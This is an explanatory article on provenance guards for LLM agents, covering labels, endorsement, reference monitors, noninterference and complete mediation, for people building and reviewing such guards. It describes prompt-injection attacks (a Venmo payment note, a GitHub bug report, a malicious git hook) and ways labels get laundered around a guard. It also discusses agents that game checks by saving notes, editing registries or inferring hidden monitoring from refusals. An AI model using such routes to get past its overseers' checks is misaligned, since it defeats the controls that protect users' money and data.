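# Provenance guards for AI agents: how labels get laundered and how to judge whether a guard holds

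## Runtime guards that check where data came from

A provenance guard is a runtime check that allows or blocks an AI agent's tool call based on the recorded origin of the data in the call. The technique belongs to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Researchers have been adapting it to agents built on large language models since the mid-2020s, because these agents read text written by strangers and can also send email, run code and pay bills.

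An agent of this kind runs in a loop. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, which are functions the program can call, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If it outputs a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the program, not the model, decides whether to execute a requested call, and a guard can act at that point.

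The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email as one string of natural language. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the model acts on them. (In direct injection, the attacker's text arrives through the user's own prompt.) *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attacker makes a small payment to the victim through the app Venmo and writes an instruction in the payment's description. When the victim later asks the agent about recent transactions, the tool returns the description with the other data, and the model requests a transfer of $100 to the attacker. The payment service and the tool both work as designed throughout, so the attacker doesn't need to break into either.

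### Why designers turned from wording to origin

The obvious defence is a detector, a small classifier that scores each tool output and drops any that resembles an injection. It needs no change to the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the tool outputs of two agent benchmarks, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs. The best caught 82% of the injections in one benchmark and all of them in the other, but it is hard to know in advance which detector will do best. PIGuard caught 95% of injections on a third benchmark but 2% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. At its default setting, it would also have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks in which nothing malicious happened. For example, it flagged a message confirming a password change.

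Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because the attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers adapt to each defence and bypassed twelve published defences, including detectors, with success rates above 90% for most.

Better training may narrow these gaps, but part of the difficulty lies in the task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-made injection to spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors scored an innocuously worded instruction inside an ordinary document between 0.003 and 0.070, where 1 means a certain attack. The instruction contained nothing harmful to recognise. Fraudulent invoices are hard to detect for the same reason, since every honest invoice also asks the reader to send money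 to an account, and the two may differ by a single string of digits. Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs no malicious instruction, and that the agent does exactly what the user asked, in the right order, but pays the wrong account.

So designers began asking a different question, which *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) phrases as "what is that string allowed to determine?", whether or not the string is malicious. OpenAI describes a similar idea in older terms. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A defender can watch the path between them without having to recognise the attack.

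### One payment through a simple guard

For example, an agent in a firm's accounts department might read suppliers' invoices from email, keep notes, and make payments. It can also consult a company registry that lists each approved supplier and its bank account. An employee asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning.

The model requests an email search. The program runs it, and the guard tags the result as untrusted because anyone can write to the inbox. The result includes an invoice with an account number. The model then requests a payment, with the amount and that account number as arguments. Before the program runs the payment tool, the guard checks the tool's rule, which requires the account number to come from a trusted source. The number is tagged untrusted, so the guard blocks the call.

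The guard would block the account number in this sequence even if the invoice came from an honest supplier and the number was correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' work, notes that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. A provenance guard checks what influenced a payment. It doesn't check whether the account number is right, and even a number from a trusted source can be out of date. But it can stop a stranger with an email address from choosing where the firm's money goes. The employee can still have the invoice paid if the number comes from the registry and the guard treats the registry as a trusted source.

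### Labels and how they combine

The tag in the example is a label, which records how trusted or how secret a value is. Most schemes give each value both a trust label and a secrecy label. The trust label ("integrity" in the security literature) is either trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label ("confidentiality") is either public or secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces these labels to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. The secrecy label comes from Bell and LaPadula's model, in which sensitive data must not flow to anyone without the authority to receive it. The trust label comes from Biba's model, in which untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require more trustworthy data.

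Each kind of label has an order. With ⊑ for "may flow to", the orders are:

trusted ⊑ untrusted  
public ⊑ secret

"Untrusted" ranks above "trusted" because the order tracks restriction, and untrusted data, like secret data, may go to fewer places. Moving a value up the order is always safe, though it makes the value less convenient to use. Treating an untrusted number as trusted can result in a lost payment.

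When the agent combines values, the result takes the least trusted and the most secret label of its parts. The formal name for this operation is the join, written ⊔. Suppose the agent writes a line that contains the account number from the invoice and the balance of the firm's own bank account from an internal ledger. The account number is untrusted but public, since the supplier prints it on every bill. The balance is trusted but secret. For the line as a whole:

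(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

The line is untrusted because of one source and confidential because of the other, so the payment tool may not take an account number from it and the agent may not mail it to the supplier. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies two corresponding policies to agents that run shell commands. An action may go ahead only if its relevant arguments and the context that produced the request all carry the trusted label. Data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

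Real systems often need more than two levels. A secrecy label can be the set of people who may read a value, and the join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the ledger, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the contract, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Fan and colleagues keep a list of sources and a four-step trust scale, which ranks trusted constants highest, followed by the user's words, tool outputs and external content. Their merge rule takes the union of the sources and the lowest of the trust levels, so ordinary processing never raises trust or erases an origin.

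In a conventional program one can follow a value from line to line, but nobody can reliably trace which words in a language model's context produced which words in its output. Costa and colleagues describe the cautious solution, which is to give the model's output the join of the labels of everything in its context. This is sound but imprecise. Once the accounts agent has read a single email, every later request in that conversation is untrusted, even a request to pay the correct account, just copied from the registry. Zhong and colleagues call this label creep, an old problem in information-flow control that is worse in agents because any part of the history could in principle affect the next call. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES limit it by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

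### Endorsement and declassification

If labels could only become more restrictive, a busy agent would soon be unable to do much. In Girrens and Wang's design, the agent completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks with label checks off and 29% with them on, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed outside data to consequential actions. Much legitimate office work involves doing exactly that, so practical schemes need authorised exceptions.

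Endorsement is a deliberate, authorised step that raises a value's trust label. For example, a clerk rings the supplier on a number already on file, confirms the new account, and marks it as trusted for this payment. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised step that lowers a value's secrecy label. The finance director might agree to tell the supplier a payment date that comes from a secret cash-flow plan, while keeping the plan itself secret.

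A good endorsement is narrow. In the design by Fan and colleagues, a trusted procedure issues a certificate that specifies which failed requirement it covers, which procedure endorsed the value, what kind of argument the value may fill, and how much trust the value can gain. The value's original sources stay on record. For example, a certificate that allows a string to be used as a payment destination does not allow it to be run as a command.

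Costa and colleagues instead limit how much information gets through. A separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With a yes-or-no answer, the text can contribute at most one bit to what follows, and a policy may allow that much influence. This works well against planted instructions because they don't fit in the answer. It works less well when the attacker only needs to control the answer itself, as with "Did the manager approve this invoice?"

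Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. The declining attention is more worrying, because an endorsement is only as reliable as the user's judgement. Labels have a practical benefit here, since a guard that can use them to clear safe calls leaves users with fewer prompts, which they may then read.

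Untrusted text can also prompt an agent to release secrets. The stricter option requires any call that sends data out to satisfy both of the policies above. A looser option, known in the literature as robust declassification, lets a secret out only when the request arose in a trusted context, on the assumption that such a release is intentional.

### The reference monitor

Rules about labels need a mechanism to enforce them, and the standard account of the properties that mechanism must have is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that one of them would attack it from the inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a design built on a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what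 the program's user may do. In an agent, the reference to check is the tool call. Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor.

- **Always invoked.** If some programs run without the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the monitor. An accounts agent with a guarded payment tool and an unguarded browser session at the bank fails this requirement, however good its guard.
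- **Tamper-proof.** Anyone who can alter the monitor can switch off the protection. A guard that consists of instructions in the model's prompt does not qualify, because the text it should police arrives in the same prompt.
- **Small enough to verify.** Analysts must be able to examine and test the mechanism completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, or even that the system always invokes it.

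Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system, including the parts that worked on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and no one could verify it.

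A language model is much harder to analyze completely, so *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps models out of the decision and uses deterministic checks to compare each action with the authority behind it and the origin of its data. Comparing labels takes little code, but the guarantee also depends on producing correct labels, which takes much more. Fan and colleagues include the tool rules, the software that carries labels and the procedures that issue certificates among the things that must work. When they inferred labels automatically on twenty real tools, partly with a language model, they got the origin right 77.4% of the time.

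The reference monitor concept also doesn't specify what the rules should be. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the mechanism as a device for containing programs and says explicitly that it is not a model of secure computing. Someone still has to define the property it should enforce, such as noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs changes no protected action. A monitor that meets all three requirements will still allow a bad call if the label on the data is wrong.

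### Laundering

Data is laundered when passing through a system makes it appear more trusted, or less secret, than its origin warrants. The digits of the account number don't change, but the record of where they came from looks more trustworthy. Endorsement also raises a label, but it is a decision by someone with the authority to make it, whereas laundering is a side effect of the route the data took.

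*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that judged transfers by the agent's earlier history, part of which an attacker could write. A single planted line, formatted like a directory entry, defeated the provenance check for 94–99% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged, because the check relied on a layout it could not authenticate. The repaired check accepted a value only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent had issued, and a planted message is not such a response. When Zhang and colleagues deployed their guard, they found a different kind of bypass, in which rewriting a parameter was enough to get past the data check. Their content-based checks also produced denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, so stricter matching risks blocking legitimate work.

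In the accounts agent, the number from the invoice could gain a more trusted label if the agent saves it in a note that keeps no labels and reads it back the next day, because the guard then treats the number as the agent's own trusted data. The same could happen through an echo tool, which is a tool whose output repeats what someone put into it. If the agent sends the number to the registry as a query and the guard trusts the whole reply, it also trusts the number repeated there. The number could also get through by an indirect signal, without being copied, if the invoice influences which of several permitted actions the agent takes and a later step reconstructs the digits from a trusted log of those actions.

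## Stating what the guard must prevent, and against which agent

Suppose text in an invoice leads the accounts agent to pay a few days early, but to the right account. Whether the guard has failed depends on what its builder promised, so the builder has to state that promise before designing the labels and checks. The usual promises range from a rule about one argument of one call to noninterference, which concerns everything the agent might have done with different inputs.

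### From one argument to the whole run

The most modest guarantee is that no untrusted value fills a sensitive argument, such as the account number in a payment. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter version and a looser one. The stricter version also requires a consequential call to come from a trusted context, while the looser one allows a message to contain untrusted text as long as its recipient is trusted. A guard can check either version from the labels on a single call. But both depend on those labels being correct, so a laundered account number can pass the check because it is labeled as trusted.

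Explicit secrecy is a promise about the data itself. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, proposed it to define what taint trackers achieve. (A taint tracker marks sensitive data and follows it through a program.) The definition separates the operations a program performs from the data it performs them on. Take one run and record its operations, then apply exactly those operations to data that differ from the original only in their secrets. If an outsider would see a different result, the operations carried some of the secret out. Costa and colleagues adopted this guarantee for their guard, FIDES, and their version amounts to:

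d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two states of the data, g is the combined effect of the recorded operations, and ≈ means an outsider cannot tell the two apart. The same definition works for trust if untrusted data replaces secrets and protected actions replace what an outsider sees.

The recorded operations don't include the decisions that led to them. A program that outputs 1 if a secret is zero and 2 otherwise satisfies explicit secrecy, because each run only outputs a constant. Yet anyone who sees the output learns whether the secret is zero. This is an implicit flow, in which information travels through the choice of action rather than through copied data.

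Whoever uses the definition must also decide what counts as data. In Costa and colleagues' formal version, only the tools' datastore counts, and the conversation is part of the program. If the model reads a number in an email and retypes it in a payment, this version, read literally, misses the copy because it treats the number as part of the recorded operations. Their label rule still catches the copy because the retyped number inherits the email's label. A specification for an agent can avoid the gap by counting the conversation as data.

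Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. It covers implicit flows too, and it defines security without referring to any mechanism. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that receives actions from several parties:

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

In this equation, α is a sequence of past actions and a is the next one. The party dom(a) performs a and sees its output. The function test gives the output of a after the machine has processed a given sequence. The function purge deletes every action by a party that the policy bars from influencing dom(a). The machine is secure if the equation holds for every α and every a, so that no party can detect whether the parties barred from influencing it did anything.

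For the accounts agent, the barred actions are strangers' emails and the output is the list of payments. Full noninterference would require the agent to make the same payments as if no stranger had written, so a stranger's emailed invoice could never trigger a payment. The agent could not do its job under that requirement, so a useful specification has to apply noninterference to only part of the payment, such as the destination.

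A version that compares two runs is easier to test. Let t stand for the trusted inputs (the employee's request, the registry and the ledger), let u and u′ be two different sets of untrusted emails, and let Pay list the payments the agent makes. Noninterference then means that, for all t, u and u′:

Pay(t, u) = Pay(t, u′)

Suppose the registry lists the supplier's account as 4410. In the first three rows below, the invoice shows 4410 in one run and 9927 in the other. In the last row, the two invoices differ only in a warning about late fees.

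| What the agent does | Payment in run 1 | Payment in run 2 | No direct copying | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the number from the invoice | 4410 | 9927 | broken | broken |
| Looks the number up in the registry | 4410 | 4410 | holds | holds |
| Copies the invoice's number if it matches the registry, and otherwise uses the registry's | 4410 | 4410 | broken | holds |
| Uses the registry's number, but pays today if it sees the warning and on Friday if not | 4410, on Friday | 4410, today | holds | broken |

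The last two rows show that neither guarantee implies the other, and Schoepe and colleagues demonstrate each direction with a small program. The third agent is harmless because no invoice can change what it pays. But it copies an untrusted number in run 1, and the same copying operation applied to the other invoice would send the money to 9927. A guard that provides noninterference may still allow this harmless kind of direct copying, even though people often rank noninterference as the stronger guarantee because it covers more kinds of flow.

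Endorsement needs a further refinement because permissions chain under an ordinary noninterference policy. If strangers may influence the clerk who verifies new account numbers, and the clerk may influence payments, then the policy must let strangers influence payments too. Rushby studies policies without this chaining, in which information may pass from one party to another only through a named intermediary. A stranger's email may then affect a payment only if the clerk acts in between. The definition doesn't specify what the clerk must check.

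A language model can also give different outputs for the same inputs. Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model in their formal treatment, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compare probabilities. For two contexts that differ only in a secret, the probability distributions of what leaves the system should differ by no more than a small amount δ. They use this condition as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their guard meets it. They also point out that a finite sample of runs can't conclusively show a violation. If the accounts agent pays today in one run and on Friday in the next, the difference may be due to the warning or to chance.

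### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A provenance guard monitors a single run as it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what such a mechanism can enforce if it has access only to the steps taken so far and can stop a program before a forbidden step. A guard that refuses a call and lets the agent continue replaces the forbidden step with an acceptable one, but this doesn't materially change what it can enforce.

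Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The bad thing must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run may make up for it. "No payment above €10,000" is a safety property, but noninterference is not, because judging it requires comparing runs.

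In the late-fee example, suppose the guard's log contains an email search, a registry lookup and a payment set for Friday. If the agent would have chosen Friday whatever the invoice contained, the run is fine. If a late-fee warning would have moved the payment to today, the invoice influenced the payment, even though the warning was absent this time. The log is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the invoice influenced the payment.

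Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, put this in terms of sets. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and a system whose set of possible runs is T satisfies P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs, and the system satisfies H if T ∈ H. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not an ordinary property.

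In one of their examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If some of its runs are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret, although each remaining run was possible before. A guard also removes runs when it refuses actions. Removing runs can't violate a safety property, but it can violate a policy about the whole set of runs, so refusals need scrutiny as well.

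Testers can run a system twice, which a monitor can't do. For some forms of noninterference, including one that requires a system to look deterministic to an outside observer, a violation always consists of two finite runs that start out looking the same and then visibly diverge. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking such a policy is equivalent to checking a safety property on two copies of the system side by side. One diverging pair is enough to show that the system violates the policy, but even a thousand matching pairs don't prove that it complies. A proof needs an adequate model of how the system behaves in both runs, and nobody has one for a language model.

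A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the policy. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. The equivalent rule for the accounts agent is "no payment after reading a stranger's email". If the monitor keeps its state between conversations, any payment it allows happens before untrusted text arrives, so the text can't have influenced it. Costa and colleagues' strict rule for consequential calls has the same effect when every email goes straight into the model's context.

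But this rule also blocks every correct payment of an invoice that the agent has read. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may bar harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over noninterference for FIDES for this reason. The practical task is to find a rule that restricts only what matters, such as one that fixes the destination of a payment but not its date.

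Several monitors working in tandem enforce all their rules together, so a builder can split a specification into clauses and check each one separately. But a monitor can't force anything to happen. Schneider notes that a promise that nobody will be refused a resource forever is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still grant it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a guard can refuse a payment but can only observe that a due date has passed. It therefore can't enforce the requirement that the agent pay honest suppliers on time, so builders need to test for that.

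### Hijacked, optimizing and adversarial agents

How much an implicit flow matters depends on who can exploit it. *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (Russo, Sabelfeld and Li, 2009) makes this distinction for ordinary programs. A hostile programmer can build implicit flows on purpose, so a tracker should follow them. In code not written to leak secrets, they are often harmless because an attacker can't use them to extract secrets efficiently. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) found support for this in real-world JavaScript, where simple taint tracking was enough for most of the security problems they studied.

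An agent's behaviour comes partly from its model and partly from whatever the model has just read, so the distinction needs three cases.

In a **hijacked agent**, text planted by an outsider misleads a model that is not itself hostile. The guard may treat the model's output as trusted as long as its context contains only trusted data. Once untrusted text arrives, the guard should treat the agent like hostile code, even though its developer meant no harm, because planted instructions can lead the model to choose between two permitted calls according to a secret. The argument rule and explicit secrecy both still hold if the labels are correct, and Costa and colleagues judge that explicit secrecy combined with safety properties stops most practical prompt injections. Noninterference holds only under something like the two-state rule, or if untrusted data never reaches whatever chooses the protected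 actions.

The threat models of three recent guards all describe this case, and none treats the model as the opponent. Costa and colleagues trust the model, the user's messages and the tool descriptions, and their attacker tampers with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, a guard designed to track the influence of refused calls. Chinaei's attacker acts only through content the agent sees, and may alter tool descriptions but not the agent's code, its system prompt or the guard. Li and colleagues' attacker writes tool descriptions, reusable skills and injected text, and adapts to each outcome, but the model stays fixed.

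An **optimizing agent** pursues its task and satisfies a check in form but not in purpose, even with no outsider involved. Suppose the guard refuses to pay the account number on an invoice, and the agent is still trying to complete the payment. It might save the number as a note and read it back, or ask the clerk to confirm the number in a message that makes it sound already verified. If it can edit the registry, it might "update" the supplier's entry and then look it up. The guard's designer may assume that such an agent isn't trying to steal money or send hidden signals, but not that it will leave a gap alone until an attacker points it out. The agent can also learn from refusals where to look for gaps. Chinaei cites experiments in which frontier models inferred hidden monitoring purely from having their actions blocked.

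The argument rule and explicit secrecy can still hold here, but only if labels persist along every route the agent can reach. An endorsement is worth less if the clerk relies on a summary the agent wrote. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all its data is trusted, with consequences similar to those of an attack. A guard that checks only provenance would let the resulting call through.

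**The adversarial agent.** Its own model works to defeat the guard, so the guard may assume nothing about what the model writes. This affects secrecy and trust differently. For secrecy, the cautious rule that joins all the labels in the model's context already assumes the worst. A hostile model can rewrite a bank balance as a poem, and the poem will still carry the secret label. The rule does not cover secrets that the model conveys by its choice of permitted calls. For trust, the same rule assumes that the model adds nothing harmful of its own. If every part of the context is trusted, the output is trusted too, even if a hostile model made up the account number. To correct this, the guard has to count the model as an untrusted source alongside the items in its context, c₁ to cₙ:

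label(output) = untrusted ⊔ label(c₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(cₙ)

Everything the model writes is then untrusted, and a rule that accepts only trusted calls blocks every payment the model requests.

Designs that rely on a trusted planner can't keep their guarantees if the planning model is hostile. CaMeL, as Chinaei describes it, extracts trusted control and data flow from the user's query. FIDES lets the planning model choose consequential calls while its context is trusted. Both protect the plan from strangers, but a hostile planning model can put the wrong payment into the plan before any stranger's text arrives, and every label will still be correct. The model is therefore part of the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

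A guarantee holds against an adversarial model if it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote. One component of Li and colleagues' guard meets this condition. It derives the agent's authority from the user's authenticated request, and nothing the model writes can create or widen that authority. Similarly, the program around the accounts agent could itself fetch the account number from the registry. A hostile model could still decide some things within those limits, such as when to pay, but it could not choose a new destination for the money.

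### A specification for the invoice agent

The request used so far, "pay the invoice that arrived this morning", is too loose for a strong guarantee. The agent has to take the supplier's name from the invoice, so a forged invoice could direct money to the wrong approved supplier even if the account number came from the registry. In the specification below, the employee names one supplier and a maximum amount in a form that the model cannot edit. Emails, their attachments and anything derived from them are untrusted. The registry and the ledger are trusted, and the agent has no permission to change either.

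1. **Destination.** Every payment goes to the account that the registry lists, at the moment of payment, for the supplier the employee named. The guard reads the entry itself. To test this, a reviewer keeps the request and the registry fixed and varies everything in the invoice, including the supplier's name and account number. The clause fails if any payment goes to another account.
2. **Amount.** Each request leads to at most one payment, which does not exceed the employee's maximum. The invoice may determine the amount below that limit, and whether the payment happens at all. The clause fails if any invoice produces a second payment or a larger one.
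3. **Secrets.** The agent sends no email outside the firm if the ledger, or anything derived from it, is in the context that produced the email. The finance director may release a specific item. A reviewer can have the agent read the ledger, directly or through a saved note, and then ask it to write to a supplier. The clause fails if the email goes out without a release.
4. **Exclusions.** The guard does not promise to hide what an outsider could infer from the timing of payments, from refusals or from the order of calls. It does not promise that the registry is correct, or that honest suppliers get paid.

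The first three clauses are safety properties, so a monitor can enforce them and a single run can reveal a violation. The destination clause also provides the noninterference that matters most here, because an invoice can affect whether money moves but not where it goes. However, the guard will block payments to a supplier's genuine new account until someone updates the registry, and it will block a harmless thank-you note written after the agent has read the ledger.

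All three clauses should hold for a hijacked or an optimizing agent, provided every payment and email passes through the guard and saved notes keep their labels. The destination and amount clauses should also hold for an adversarial agent. A reviewer can check the adversarial case by replacing the model with a script that issues any calls the reviewer chooses. If the script can send money to an unlisted account, the guarantee depended on the model's good behaviour.

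## Checking that no action goes around the guard

The accounts agent's specification holds only if every payment and every email passes through the guard. This property, called complete mediation, is the first of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Proofs about guards usually assume it, so someone has to check it by inspecting the deployment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked security definitions for agents, lists it among seven assumptions that the deployment has to establish, and notes that an unmediated browser breaks them. Chinaei's monitor sits between the model and the tool server, and nothing can go around it only because the deployment model rules out any other path.

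### Listing every route to an effect

It is safer to start from the effects that the specification restricts, here money or information leaving the firm, than from the agent's list of tools. Two tools with different checks can often produce the same effect, as *Metis* (2026) points out, so a gate needs to report which paths to an effect it covers. Those paths can be found by working back from each effect to everything that could cause it. Credentials are a good guide, since any program that can use the bank login can make a payment.

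Routes around a guard are easy to miss. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel, the privileged core that controls the hardware, checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths were checked. A rebuilt inventory counted 59 paths and found six that reached protected resources with no check. All six were system calls, the lower-level requests that programs make to the kernel. The 20 registered tools all passed, so a review of the tools alone would have missed these gaps.

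Suppose the firm built its accounts agent on a general-purpose platform that also supplies a shell, a browser, helper agents and a scheduler. The inventory might look like this:

| Route | What it can do | How to check or close it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Move money | Confirm that only the guard's process holds the bank credentials |
| Email tool | Send data out, including through forwarding rules and calendar invitations | Apply the secrets clause to every function of the mail account, not just "send" |
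| Browser | Pay through the bank's website, or send data in a web form | Remove it, or delete saved logins and route its traffic through the guard |
| Shell | Anything the agent's user account can do | Remove it, or run it without credentials on a machine whose only network connection leads to the guard |
| Sub-agent | Call tools for the main agent | Send its calls through the same guard, with the main agent's labels and no extra authority |
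| Scheduled job | Act after the conversation has ended | Store the original request and labels with the job, and check again when it runs |
| Folder that the bank's software uploads every night | Move money when someone saves a file there | Treat writing to the folder as a payment |
| Reply to the employee | Send data out, if displaying the reply loads an image from a web address | Turn off remote content, or treat the reply as an outgoing email |

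Agents that change over time make the list harder to maintain. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools, start helper processes and save their state. The runtime separates what an agent can request from what it has authority to affect, and a new tool expands only what it can request. A helper gets no more authority than its parent, and restoring a saved state does not bring back permissions revoked since the save. The runtime checks authority where a program accesses a file or the network, because a check in a tool's wrapper protects only the calls that go through the wrapper.

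The check also has to finish before the action takes effect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that doesn't meet this standard and doesn't claim to. The service runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. It also covers requests through one of OpenAI's APIs but not another, and it can stop a conversation only when the request preserves context in certain ways. Such monitoring is a useful backup, but it can't enforce a rule about payments.

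Simultaneous requests can also get past the guard. If the agent submits two payments at once and the guard checks both before recording either, it approves each as if it were the only one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore requires the monitor to decide one request at a time. It also requires the monitor to approve each read before untrusted content reaches the model, so a complete inventory includes the routes by which data comes in.

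### Shells and other general tools

A shell accepts any command the operating system can run. The guard checks one tool with one argument, a line of text, but if that line runs a script, the effects also depend on what the script contains, which the agent may have written earlier, and on every program the script starts. A command that appears to tidy the agent's notes could also upload the ledger. Builders can move the check to the edge of the machine, replace the shell with narrower tools, or require each tool to declare its effects.

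Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, take the first approach, sandboxing. They run an unmodified agent in a virtual machine with a monitor outside it. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. The monitor can release an operation, refuse it, or hold it while the agent carries on with a temporary copy. Holding helps when the harm only shows later. In their example, a web guide leads the agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the user commits code. Many legitimate projects also install hooks, so the monitor holds the change. When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the transfer, and a language model acting as reviewer discards the hook based on this evidence.

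On AgentDojo, this design reduced the attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve the forbidden action) from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. A strict version that refused everything the policy could not clear was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. Mediation added about two milliseconds per operation.

The sandbox gives a stronger guarantee about mediation than about provenance. Even a hostile agent can't produce an outside effect unless the monitor releases it, provided the monitored channels are the only ones and the host machine is sound. But the monitor can't follow a value inside the agent, so when Hempel and colleagues judge whether an effect is authorised, they assume the agent doesn't deliberately disguise where its values came from.

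*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks individual system calls, so it can block one harmful operation inside a command and let the rest finish. A language model decides the cases that a preset profile doesn't cover. The system can also extend an approval from one file to everything in a folder above it, which saves time but lets later operations through without a new decision.

Narrower tools need less machinery to guard them. If the payment tool takes only a supplier's name and an amount, and looks up the account number in the registry, the model cannot supply a stranger's account number. A reviewer can read the whole tool in a few minutes. But the agent can no longer do things its builders didn't foresee. Leaving the shell off the model's list of tools is not enough if the surrounding program would still run a shell command when the model requests one.

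Under the third approach, each tool comes with a machine-readable declaration of what it reads, writes and sends, and the guard checks calls against it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, states the conditions this depends on. Tools must do only what they declare, and every relevant send, write or delegation must pass through a point that the policy models. The approach suits a narrow tool such as a registry lookup, but it helps little with a shell, because an accurate declaration would have to include every possible read, write and send.

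Narrower tools are the better choice for the accounts agent because it can do its whole job without a shell. A coding agent can hardly work without a shell, so it needs the sandbox.

### Gateways for tool protocols

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for listing and calling tools. Because all calls have the same form, one gateway can check them for many agents. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents such a gateway, SAMOS. The deployer registers the tool servers with SAMOS and lists it in the agent's configuration instead of the servers. Each tool has a high or low secrecy label for what it reads and another for what it writes, plus optional notes on the files, network addresses and programs it needs. The gateway tracks a single secrecy label for the whole session.

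Ntousakis tests the idea on a known weakness in GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts a bug report in a user's public project, with instructions to collect information from the user's other projects. When the user asks the agent to deal with open reports, the agent reads a private project and posts information from it in the public one. SAMOS marks the session as public when the agent reads the public reports, and the gateway then blocks the attempt to read the private project.

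The same tool reads public and private projects, so a fixed label on the tool is the same for both uses. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report how secret its data is or splitting the tool in two. The case study shows the gateway can stop this attack, but a single case doesn't show how much ordinary work such coarse labels would block.

A gateway also checks only the traffic between agents and tools, so it misses any request that a tool sends to another service by itself. Ntousakis assumes that tools behave correctly. A partial remedy is to turn the notes on each tool into restrictions on its container, so that a tool with no declared need for the network gets no network access. If the agent can edit the configuration file, it can connect to a tool server directly, so the servers should refuse connections from anything except the gateway.

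### Why PACE checks each call as it happens

Li and colleagues argue that, for some tools, no review before installation can be thorough enough to let a firm skip this work. They describe a mail skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions, whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The safe and leaking versions have the same code and interface, but the safe version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the leaking version's tell it to copy a password from its context.

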